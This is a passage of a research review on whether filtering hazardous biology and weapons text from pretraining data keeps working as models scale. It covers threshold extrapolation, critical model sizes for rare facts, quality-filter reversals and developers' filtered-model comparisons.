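Snell and colleagues use fine-tuning to predict thresholds. They found that a model fine-tuned on a task scores above chance at a higher pretraining loss, when it is still too weak to do the task from a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weaker models. The researchers vary the amount of data, track how the threshold moves, and extrapolate back to almost no fine-tuning.

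They describe accuracy with a flat line followed by a ramp:

accuracy = b + s × max(T − L, 0)

Here b is roughly the chance level, L is pretraining loss, T is the threshold loss and s is the slope after the threshold. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

T(D) = c + k × (log D)^q

They fit both equations jointly to results from many fine-tuned checkpoints. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

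To test the method, the researchers fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked (ratio of training compute) |
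|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so a factor of 4.3 is about eleven months' warning. This would be useful to a developer about to train its next model, but it is far smaller than the millionfold distance from the small filtered families to the frontier. The criterion for success is also fairly loose. On the invented loss curve used earlier, a difference of 0.1 near 10²¹ FLOP corresponds to almost four times as much compute, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

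Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted a threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the series to check this against.

### Whether the method is fair to filtered models

An unfiltered model may already have the relevant knowledge and need only practice in using it, while a filtered model has to learn that knowledge from the fine-tuning data. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark's own test questions and evaluated on a separate set. Doing the same with hazard questions would teach a filtered model some of what the filter removed, which could make its threshold seem closer than it is.

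Extrapolating back to almost no fine-tuning should correct for this, provided that the formula for T(D) describes both families. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning moves the threshold by speeding up a change inside the model or by bringing out an ability the model already has. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, a filtered model would respond weakly and the method would correctly place its threshold further away. If it mostly teaches new ones, the threshold may move differently in each family. Researchers should at least fit the formula to each family separately.

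Snell and colleagues applied the method to two series of OpenLLaMA models trained on different corpora. Since pretraining losses on different corpora aren't comparable, they measured every model's loss on the same held-out web text. They correctly predicted which series would pass the MMLU threshold first, with an error well below 0.1 for each. Neither corpus was a filtered version of the other, but the test shows that the method can work when only the training data differ.

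A strong filter may also put the two thresholds too far apart to predict both from the same models. Suppose an unfiltered family passes at 10²² FLOP and researchers' largest model used a quarter of that compute. They could probably predict the unfiltered threshold. With a slowdown of 30, the filtered threshold would be at 120 times that model's compute, well beyond the method's range. They could conclude that the filtered family won't pass soon, but couldn't predict when it will.

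Fine-tuning both models on general questions, as Rathi and Radford did, avoids most of the unfairness because it teaches them the format without giving the filtered one much hazard knowledge. It can therefore remove a threshold caused by the format but not one caused by missing knowledge.

### Rare facts and a critical model size

Leakage could create another threshold, because the hazard knowledge that gets past a filter is rare in the corpus. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that models below a critical size learn almost none of the knowledge that makes up a small share of their training text. Above that size, they quickly learn most of it.

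The researchers invented 320,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts out as short biographies with varied wording and mixed them into FineWeb-Edu, so that the biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training text. They then trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens and asked them to complete sentences about the invented people. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then quickly rose above 60%. That size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share of the text.

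A similar change occurred when the model stayed at 70 million parameters and the share of biographies in the text varied. At a share of 25%, the model got 0.8% of the answers right, barely more than the 0.4% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 7% when the share was 30%, 40% when it was 40%, and 58% when it was 45%. These are averages over three seeds. Accuracy rose steeply, but over almost a doubling of the share.

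Training for longer did not help much. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The jump also appeared in validation loss, a smooth measure, so exact-match scoring doesn't explain it. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in two simple reasoning tasks, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest number in a list.

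Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces total loss most. They assume that loss on web text follows a power law in model size M:

web loss = constant + A × M^(−α)

An extra unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces loss by about α × A × M^(−α−1), which gets smaller as the model grows. A unit spent on memorizing facts reduces loss in proportion to how often each fact appears, whatever the model's size. A small model therefore gains more from web text and ignores the facts. The critical size is where the two gains are equal:

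M_critical ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1 / (α + 1))

Here r is the share of the corpus that contains the facts, and p is the frequency of each fact within that share. Their product is each fact's frequency in the whole corpus.

To test this formula, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others and reduced the total share to 1%. For each model size, they found the lowest frequency at which the model still learned the facts reliably. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted 1.283, based on an α of 0.283 fitted to web loss. Learning a fact that is ten times rarer therefore takes a model 7.4 times larger, compared with the predicted 6 times.

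Tests on real facts also provide some evidence. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues estimated popularity from Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

### What a critical size would do to the gap

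Suppose a filter misses one mention in ten of every hazard fact. Each fact is then ten times rarer and, by the measured relation, filtered models must be 7.4 times larger to learn it. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of model size, so this takes about 54 times as much compute. If the filter misses one mention in a hundred, the filtered models must be 54 times larger and need about 3,000 times as much compute.

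How the gap changes with model size depends on which mentions the filter misses. If it misses the same fraction of mentions for every fact, the filtered family's learning curve has the same shape as the unfiltered family's but is shifted to larger models. If the facts also vary widely in frequency, the gap opens and closes gradually. But a filter may catch common topics more reliably than obscure ones, leaving all facts at about the same low frequency in the filtered data. As models get larger, the unfiltered family would then learn the facts one after another, while the filtered family would learn almost none at first and then nearly all of them at about the same size.

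In an invented example, the most common hazard facts appear 100 times as often as the rarest, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. After filtering, every fact appears a tenth as often as the rarest did before. The unfiltered family starts learning the facts at 100 million parameters. The measured relation then gives these results.

| Parameters | Facts learned, unfiltered | Facts learned, filtered | Gap (points) |
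|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 740 million | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 5.4 billion | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 35 billion | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 50 billion | 100% | nearly 100% | near 0 |

The filtered family passes its critical size at about 40 billion parameters. A researcher with models of up to 5.4 billion parameters would see the gap widen with each larger model and see no sign that it would later close. Measuring loss instead of accuracy might not help, because the filtered models' loss on these facts would also stay almost flat until the jump. The growing slowdowns in published families are therefore compatible with a gap that later closes.

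A filter could also miss every mention of a few facts and catch every mention of the rest. The missed facts would be as common as they were before filtering, so filtered and unfiltered models would learn them at about the same size. No model of any size could memorize the other facts from the filtered text. A leakage rate of 10% could describe this case or one in which the filter misses a tenth of the mentions of every fact, so developers would need to know how the misses are distributed.

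### Whether hazard filters have a critical size

The idea that leaked hazard text behaves like these biographies is a conjecture. Biographies made up 10% to 40% of the corpus in the main experiments and 1% in the test of the formula, while leaked hazard text would usually be far rarer. Gu and colleagues' models also trained on the same facts about 100 times in a typical run, but some leaked facts may appear only once or twice. The theory assumes that a model has trained long enough to use its capacity well, so the theory doesn't cover facts that the model has trained on only a few times.

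Real hazard knowledge is also connected to other knowledge. The theory assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, as with an invented person's birth date, which nobody can work out from the rest of the corpus. But a model that knows general biology might infer some of what a filter removed or need fewer mentions to learn it, so a filtered model could catch up earlier and more gradually than the formula implies. Gu and colleagues expect that jumps may be less visible when a dataset mixes different kinds of knowledge, though they think individual facts would still have thresholds.

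Rathi and Radford warn that large enough models might learn from the few samples a filter misses, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. This could happen if models gain that ability at a critical size. They also mention that filtering could lose its effect if a capable model learns from a few examples that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A more accurate filter would delay learning from missed samples by making hazard facts rarer in the training data. It would do much less against learning from a prompt, which depends mainly on general ability that filtering is meant to preserve.

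They expect filtering to remain useful even if this happens. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, which would give monitoring software more text in which to detect misuse. That protection depends on the developer controlling access to the model, so it would not help once someone has the weights.

No published model family has shown the downturn, and Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters. Researchers could look for a critical size with less compute by adding invented facts to a filtered corpus at several known frequencies, from one mention to thousands. Training a model family on this corpus would show how large a model has to be to learn facts of each frequency. Researchers could then count how often real hazard facts get through the filter and estimate the size at which a model would start to learn them.

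## Quality filters whose benefit shrank or reversed with compute

Nobody has trained hazard-filtered models large enough to show whether the gap eventually closes, but researchers have compared quality filters over a wider range of scales. A quality filter removes text that looks repetitive, garbled or uninformative, so that a model learns more from each training token. These filters help small models a lot, but the benefit often shrinks as compute grows, and in some experiments the unfiltered model ends up better. An unfiltered model overtakes a quality-filtered one by learning from the text that the filter removed. In the hazard domain, that would widen the gap, so these results don't imply that hazard filters will fail in large models.

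### Large models that did better on unfiltered text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used standard filters to make five versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 340 million |
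| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% | 300 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, to find the lowest loss each dataset could produce with any amount of compute. They averaged loss over general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text.

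At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered model was still behind four of the five filtered ones after training on 100 billion tokens, and it showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million or more, the unfiltered model eventually beat all five, and it did so earlier at larger sizes. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

The strictest filter left so little text that a large model would soon exhaust it. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results. But the experiment tests filtering when text is scarce, and the filtered models probably did worse partly because they had nothing new left to learn.

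The researchers also added junk to the sample. In one test, they added web documents after shuffling the words in each, which destroyed the sentences. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse. At 330 million parameters, models trained with the shuffled documents overtook the model without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times as long as the original sample. That model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled document about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that they are related.

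The paper's explanation is that a large model can process good and bad text with separate components, while a small one has to use the same components for both. This is supported by a simple mathematical model in the paper, which has to learn several unrelated tasks with limited capacity. The tasks interfere only when they exceed that capacity. The shuffled documents also support the explanation, because they gave no advantage on the first token of a document, where a model can't yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

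### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOP

Mohri and colleagues then estimated how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of a Common Crawl collection to beat training on only the part that passes the RefinedWeb filter. For each combination of model size and sample size, they looked for the crossing point, which is the smallest number of training tokens at which a model trained on the unfiltered text beats the best result a same-size model can get from the filtered text.

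The number of training tokens needed to reach the crossing point grew faster than the sample. A 1-billion-parameter model reached it after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion, so a sample 15 times larger took about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossing point on the smallest sample but apparently never would on the largest.

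For each model size, they fitted a quadratic on logarithmic axes to the crossing points, some of which were extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. They then chose one point on each curve by fixing the training recipe at either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Each point gives a sample size and the compute needed for the unfiltered model to outperform the filtered one. A power law through these points reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP at 240 trillion tokens under either recipe.

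The two recipes imply very different training runs. With 600 tokens per parameter,

10³⁰ = 6 × parameters × (600 × parameters)

which gives about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the collection. With four passes, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement on compute is mildly reassuring, but both estimates start from the same measured crossings and would share any error in them.

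The extrapolation is much longer than the one needed for hazard filters. The full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, on which the 1-billion-parameter model crossed at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the projection extends more than a billionfold in compute. The fits have an R² above 0.99, but this is weak evidence because each line has at most five points, one per model size. Duplicates are another concern because they are rarer in a small random sample than in the full collection, though the researchers doubt that this would change their general conclusion.

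Taken at face value, the projection suggests that basic cleaning will remain useful for some time. The threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP is about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. At fivefold yearly growth, training compute would reach it in a little over four years. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

### How much text to keep as compute grows

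Most filters can be made stricter or looser, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how the best setting changes with compute. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of tokens, or on all of them. They used Nemotron-CC, a lightly cleaned collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic.

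The best share to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 30% at 10²³. The researchers summarized the trend as

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is compute. They report a similar pattern in a second web collection. The models never trained on the same text twice, so a shortage of text can't explain the trend. Larger models seem to get more out of lower-ranked documents even when better ones are still available. When the researchers fixed the model size and only trained for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. Model size therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training, as it did in the Common Crawl experiments.

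The models behind the formula stopped at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is already an extrapolation. If the formula held all the way to 100%, no filtering would be best at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than the estimated compute of Grok 4 and about 25,000 times lower than the threshold of Mohri and colleagues. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because one concerns cleaning raw web text and the other concerns selecting from text that is already fairly clean. The paper behind the formula also cautions that another curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. Still, the difference shows that a general finding that larger models need less filtering is of little use for predicting when a particular filter stops helping.

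### Filters that change the scaling exponent

The earlier formulas for the slowdown depend heavily on whether filtering changes the scaling exponent or only the constant in front of it. The best evidence that data filters can change both comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They prepared 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text, and trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using each document only once. They fitted each version with the same form of law that Bhagia and colleagues used for task loss, with one exponent for parameters (α) and another for training tokens (β). Both exponents and their constants varied between versions. An exponent and its constant tended to rise together, and because a higher exponent lowers loss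 while a higher constant raises it, the loss curves often crossed. A filter that gave the lowest loss in small models could therefore give higher loss than others in larger ones.

One of the filters removed offensive documents, which makes it more like a hazard filter than the others because it selects text by content. In one set of fits, it raised α from 0.35 to 0.43 and lowered β from 0.25 to 0.20. Larger models then helped more, but extra training text helped less. If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the combined exponent is

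α × β / (α + β)

which falls from 0.147 to 0.136. But the paper's main comparison gives a rise from 0.12 to 0.13 for the same filter. Even with this many models, the direction of a small change in the exponent depends on which fit one uses. The hazard-filtered families have far fewer models, so small differences between their exponents deserve even less confidence.

The loss floor, E, is even harder to estimate. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the law to 299 combinations of training and test text. In 59% of them, the estimated floor was below 0.1, which is implausibly low for real text. The failure rate was at most 23% on general text such as books and web pages, but at least 92% on code, foreign languages and academic papers. Even when the test text came from the same source as the training text, they could estimate the floor only with models of at least 2 billion parameters and at least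 5 billion training tokens.

This is a serious problem for extrapolating hazard-domain loss. In theory, the floor is roughly the unpredictability of the test text plus a penalty for how much the training text differs from it. Hazard text is specialized, and filtering makes the training text even less like it, so the floor should rise. A standard fit would tend to put the floor near zero instead and miss a permanent gap. Ardalani and colleagues reduced the failures to 3.3% by pulling each estimate towards a theoretical value, and the differences between filters remained. Researchers could do the same for hazard filters, although the result would then depend partly on the theory.

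### A reversal between two small models

Some effects reverse well below frontier scale. *The Magic Correlations* compares FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb as the web portion of the training data. On tasks that involve judging whether one statement follows from another, FineWeb-Edu's educational text raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. The larger models took only about 18 times as much compute to train.

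Educational text still helped on science questions, by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger. Science is closer to what a hazard filter removes, so this result is compatible with stable effects on specialist knowledge. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and models this small often score near chance on inference tasks, so noise may explain part of the reversal.

### What carries over to hazard filters

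Quality filters differ from hazard filters mainly in their measure of success, which is a better model overall rather than a worse model in one domain. When a large unfiltered model overtakes a quality-filtered one, it has learned something useful from the removed text. If the same happened with hazard text, the unfiltered model's lead in the hazard domain would grow, as it did in the medical families of Rathi and Radford.

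A quality filter rarely removes the only source of grammar or common knowledge, because a model can learn both from almost any large body of text. A hazard filter, however, may remove nearly every document that explains a particular technique. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested something close to this by training 6.7-billion-parameter models, each on the 10% of text most similar to a single benchmark. The model trained on text resembling HellaSwag's everyday scenes had the best HellaSwag score but answered 15.6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for a model trained on text resembling trivia questions.

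Each of these models was trained with about 14 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, so selecting documents can still withhold many facts at that scale. But a hazard filter removes far less than 90% of the corpus, and the experiment used only one model size.

The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in specific documents. Compared with no selection, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 on easy science questions but only 1.8 on a test of pronouns. This would favor hazard filters, since the most dangerous details are probably concentrated too. However, the pattern isn't consistent. The factor was only 2.8 on WebQuestions, which also tests factual knowledge, but 9.5 on everyday physical reasoning.

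The finding about shuffled text is less encouraging, because it shows that large models can learn from text that looks almost worthless. A hazard filter might miss badly scanned papers or fragments of forum posts, and these could teach a large model more than a small one. But the experiment measured average loss on ordinary text, which can fall when a model learns which words occur together. Instructions depend on the order of their steps, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can recover that order from shuffled words.

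Mohri and colleagues also give a formula for when filtering helps, and it has an unwelcome implication for hazard filters. They assume that a large, well-trained model answers a question by taking a weighted vote among similar training examples. Filtering then changes the loss on the correct answer by

change in loss = log(p + (1 − p) × w / k)

where p is the probability of the correct answer before filtering. The filter keeps a share k of the similar examples that give the correct answer and a share w of those that give another answer.

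Suppose p is 60% and the filter removes 90% of both kinds of example. Then w equals k, the logarithm is zero, and the filter has no effect on the answer. If it instead removes 99% of the correct examples and 90% of the others, the probability of the correct answer drops to 13%. In such a model, the filter's effect would depend on how the composition of the leaked text differs from that of the removed text, not on how much text leaks. Real models fall short of this ideal, especially on facts that appear only a few times in their training data, as Gu and colleagues found with their invented biographies. But if models come closer to it as they grow, a filter that leaks a representative sample of hazard text will gradually lose its effect.

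The quality-filter results apply most directly to the retain domain. Every hazard filter removes some harmless text, and losing useful text seems to hurt larger models more. Rathi and Radford found the opposite with their aggressive token filters, which came closer to the desired combination of losses as models grew. Their models had plenty of other text to train on, whereas the Common Crawl models had to repeat their data. How much a hazard filter degrades a frontier model may therefore depend on how much spare text the developer has. Removing 8% of documents does little harm if the rest is more than the model can use, but a developer that already repeats its data would lose text that a larger model could have learned more from.

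## Single comparisons at larger scale and developers' reports

The paired families stop at 5 billion parameters, and most filter a harmless subject such as medicine. The other evidence comes from single comparisons in which developers filtered text related to weapons. One of these is well documented, but the companies' own accounts give much less detail. A single comparison can't show a trend, but it can be used to check one fitted to smaller models.

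### Biology filtered out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, using 80 tokens per parameter where the smaller families used 20. (Their own figure is higher, at 3.1 × 10²², mainly because it includes calculations their software repeated to save memory.) They stopped once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. The unfiltered model's final score was 52.8%. Two open models of similar size that trained on far more text, OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score 67% and 72%, so even the unfiltered model was only moderately proficient in the subject.

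Part of any WMDP score comes from guessing. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions, and each scored between 50% and 55%. They dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868 "robust" questions. They also made a completion version of the test, which measures the probability the model gives to each answer without showing the other options, adjusts for length, and selects the answer with the highest result. This works for 1,076 of the questions.

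The table covers both main filters and three variants. The word list removes every document that contains at least two listed terms. Adding the classifier restores flagged documents that look harmless, and the lenient classifier restores most of them. The final phase is the last 50 billion tokens.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Robust questions | Completion version | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
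| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List and lenient classifier | List and lenient classifier | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

In the completion version, the four stronger filters brought scores down to within 2.6 points of chance. On the robust questions, the models trained with those filters stayed 9 to 12 points above chance. General biology knowledge probably helps a model rule out wrong options when it can compare them.

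The gap depends on the version of the test. The unfiltered model outscores the one filtered by word list throughout by 13 points on all the biology questions, about 8 on the robust ones and 12 in the completion version. The gap is 24 points (73% against 49%) on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped. Guessing from the options evidently takes some knowledge of the subject, and filtering removed much of it. Dropping those questions gives a cleaner test of knowledge but a smaller gap, so forecasters have to specify which version they are predicting.

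The four stronger filters differ by less than 3 points in either version, and the unfiltered model's score on the robust questions varies between 43.0% and 43.6% across the paper's tables, so the order of these filters means little. The lenient filter is clearly weaker. It removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final phase, but it eliminated about 60% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance in the completion version. On the robust questions it eliminated 28% of the margin, compared with 42% for the word list, which removed about nine times as many documents in the main phase. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore seems to come from a small share of the corpus.

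The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was hazardous. Most of the test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The list may miss more in forum posts and other informal text, and a larger corpus would contain more of that text.

Filtering did little harm elsewhere. Scores on MMLU, which includes some biology and virology, fell by at most 1.8 points. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately, and O'Brien later wrote that filtering had not notably degraded performance there. He added that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. One filtered model averaged 57.9% over four general benchmarks, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of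 predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model had lost 16 points during its final phase of training. The higher average is therefore no reason to think that filtering improves a model.

The filtered models might have done badly because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after applying the word list to the examples. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap remained the same.

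The team also fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter removes. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, but in loss on journal articles, not in answering medical questions. The two results are therefore compatible and are not evidence that larger filtered models are harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 305 million tokens is not a large amount, since anyone able to fine-tune a model briefly can continue at little extra cost. They expect that collecting suitable text would be harder.

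### A gap curve over training

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, but they released intermediate checkpoints, which the research group EleutherAI hosts online. The model card for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 101 checkpoints for each main-phase model and 11 for each final-phase model. If the main-phase checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 5 billion tokens apart and run from 2 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone could test the filtered and unfiltered models at each checkpoint and plot the gap.

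Researchers could also use the checkpoints to measure the slowdown, by finding the point at which the unfiltered model first reached the filtered model's final loss on hazard text, as Roland and colleagues did with their smaller models. With this checkpoint spacing, they could measure slowdowns of up to about 100.

Scores are already available for the end of each phase. The table compares the unfiltered model with the one filtered by word list throughout.

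| Training tokens | Robust, unfiltered | Robust, filtered | Gap (points) | Completion, unfiltered | Completion, filtered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 38.3% | 33.3% | 5.0 | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 |
| 550 billion | 43.0% | 35.4% | 7.6 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 |

Both gaps widened, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, and with the classifier added in both phases, the completion gap narrowed from 11.3 to 10.6 points. The final phase also used different text, including about 30% academic papers and encyclopedia articles, in a mixture that the team had designed to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score.

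Even a full curve over training could differ considerably from a curve over model size. During training, the model stays at 6.9 billion parameters while the number of tokens per parameter rises from less than 1 to about 73 by the end of the main phase. In experiments by Held and colleagues, gaps between kinds of text barely changed when a small model trained for longer, but they did change when the model grew. Gu and colleagues found that a model below the critical size for rare facts learned almost none of them however long it trained. A filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model could therefore learn almost nothing from leaked text throughout its run, even if a much larger model would learn from the same text.

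A checkpoint from the middle of a run also usually has a higher loss than a model that finished training with the same compute, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces loss. This affects both models in the pair, so it should partly cancel, but it would distort a comparison with families of finished small models.

The checkpoints are better suited to testing whether filtering changes the relationship between task loss and accuracy, because the model with the lenient filter scores above chance. Early checkpoints will probably score too close to chance to be useful, since even the unfiltered model scored only 38% on the robust questions after 500 billion tokens.

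### Anthropic's pair

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a matched pair of models trained at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from one model's training data, and drew that data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores did not drop significantly on harmless chemistry and biology questions, or on general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code.

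Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each score. The effect is probably real, but if that figure is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

The result is hard to use for extrapolation because Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. Without parameter and training token counts, nobody outside Anthropic can plot this pair's gap against compute. The unfiltered model's score of 33.7% suggests that it knew less about the subject than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, though the two research groups may have used different sets of WMDP questions.

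Comparing the reduction of a third with the word list's 46% on all the biology questions doesn't establish a trend, because the filters and corpora differ and the percentage itself changes with scale. In the earlier invented example, filtering causes a 30-fold slowdown at every scale, but it removes 89% of the margin over chance at 10²⁰ FLOP, 80% at 10²² and 28% at 10²⁴. A filter that caused a constant slowdown would therefore seem to weaken as models grew.

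Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the effect of filtering with it. They tested classifiers on synthetic documents, and the best was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on the text their smaller classifier had flagged, filtering no longer reduced the WMDP score but raised it slightly. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents. Rathi and Radford found a regular relationship between classifier error and slowdown, but a developer would have to measure the error on real pretraining text to use it.

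### OpenAI's comparison of two different models

Filtering appears to have had little effect in OpenAI's comparison. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss-120b's pretraining data for hazardous biology, using a filter built for the earlier GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. The two models perform similarly on general science and mathematics, so the researchers expected gpt-oss-120b to do worse on biology. However, after both were trained to stop refusing dangerous questions, they performed similarly on biology too.

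Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. That conclusion is too strong because gpt-oss and o4-mini are not a matched pair. Another difference between them could have raised gpt-oss's biology scores enough to hide a loss. The comparison also mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. If o4-mini's data went through the same hazard filter, the comparison doesn't test that filter at all.

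Halving the data is also a weak intervention. In the 800-million-parameter models of Roland and colleagues, a filter that missed half of its target caused a slowdown of only about 1.2. Gu and colleagues' measurements on invented facts imply that learning a fact that is half as common requires a model 1.8 times larger, which takes about 3.3 times as much compute. Either effect would be hard to see when comparing two models that were trained differently. The result is good evidence that halving biology data achieves little in a capable model, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of removing 90% or 99% of hazardous text.

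Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more reassuringly, that if halving the biology data makes little difference, someone who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not quickly gain much either.

### Anthropic's later view and O'Brien's reply

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on training-data filtering to reduce chemical and biological weapons risks. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on models' abilities in these areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved these results, but he thought success would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers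 that screen a deployed model's conversations, though Wei did not rule out filtering for other risks.

Wei's account is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues. The fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is a third of the margin over chance but less than 3 percentage points. Wei was judging whether filtering would make a model unhelpful to someone building a weapon, which is a much higher standard than a lower multiple-choice score.

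O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that outsiders need more evidence before changing their minds either way. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filter was, whether the company had replaced the removed text with harmless biology, and whether its tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The last question matters most for judging the effect of scale, because Wei gave no model sizes. The small effects Wei reported could mean that the gap closes in large models, but a narrow filter or a demanding test could equally explain them.

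Wei's point about tools has some experimental support. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered biology questions well. A model that can find and use such passages needs less knowledge from pretraining. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models could therefore keep growing with compute on closed-book tests while shrinking on tasks where models have a search tool.

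In an article accompanying their paper, O'Brien and colleagues note that no company that reports filtering for safety has described its method, how much text it removed, or precisely how much the filter changed the model's capabilities. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how filtering scales but lacked the compute, and hoped to do so in 2026.

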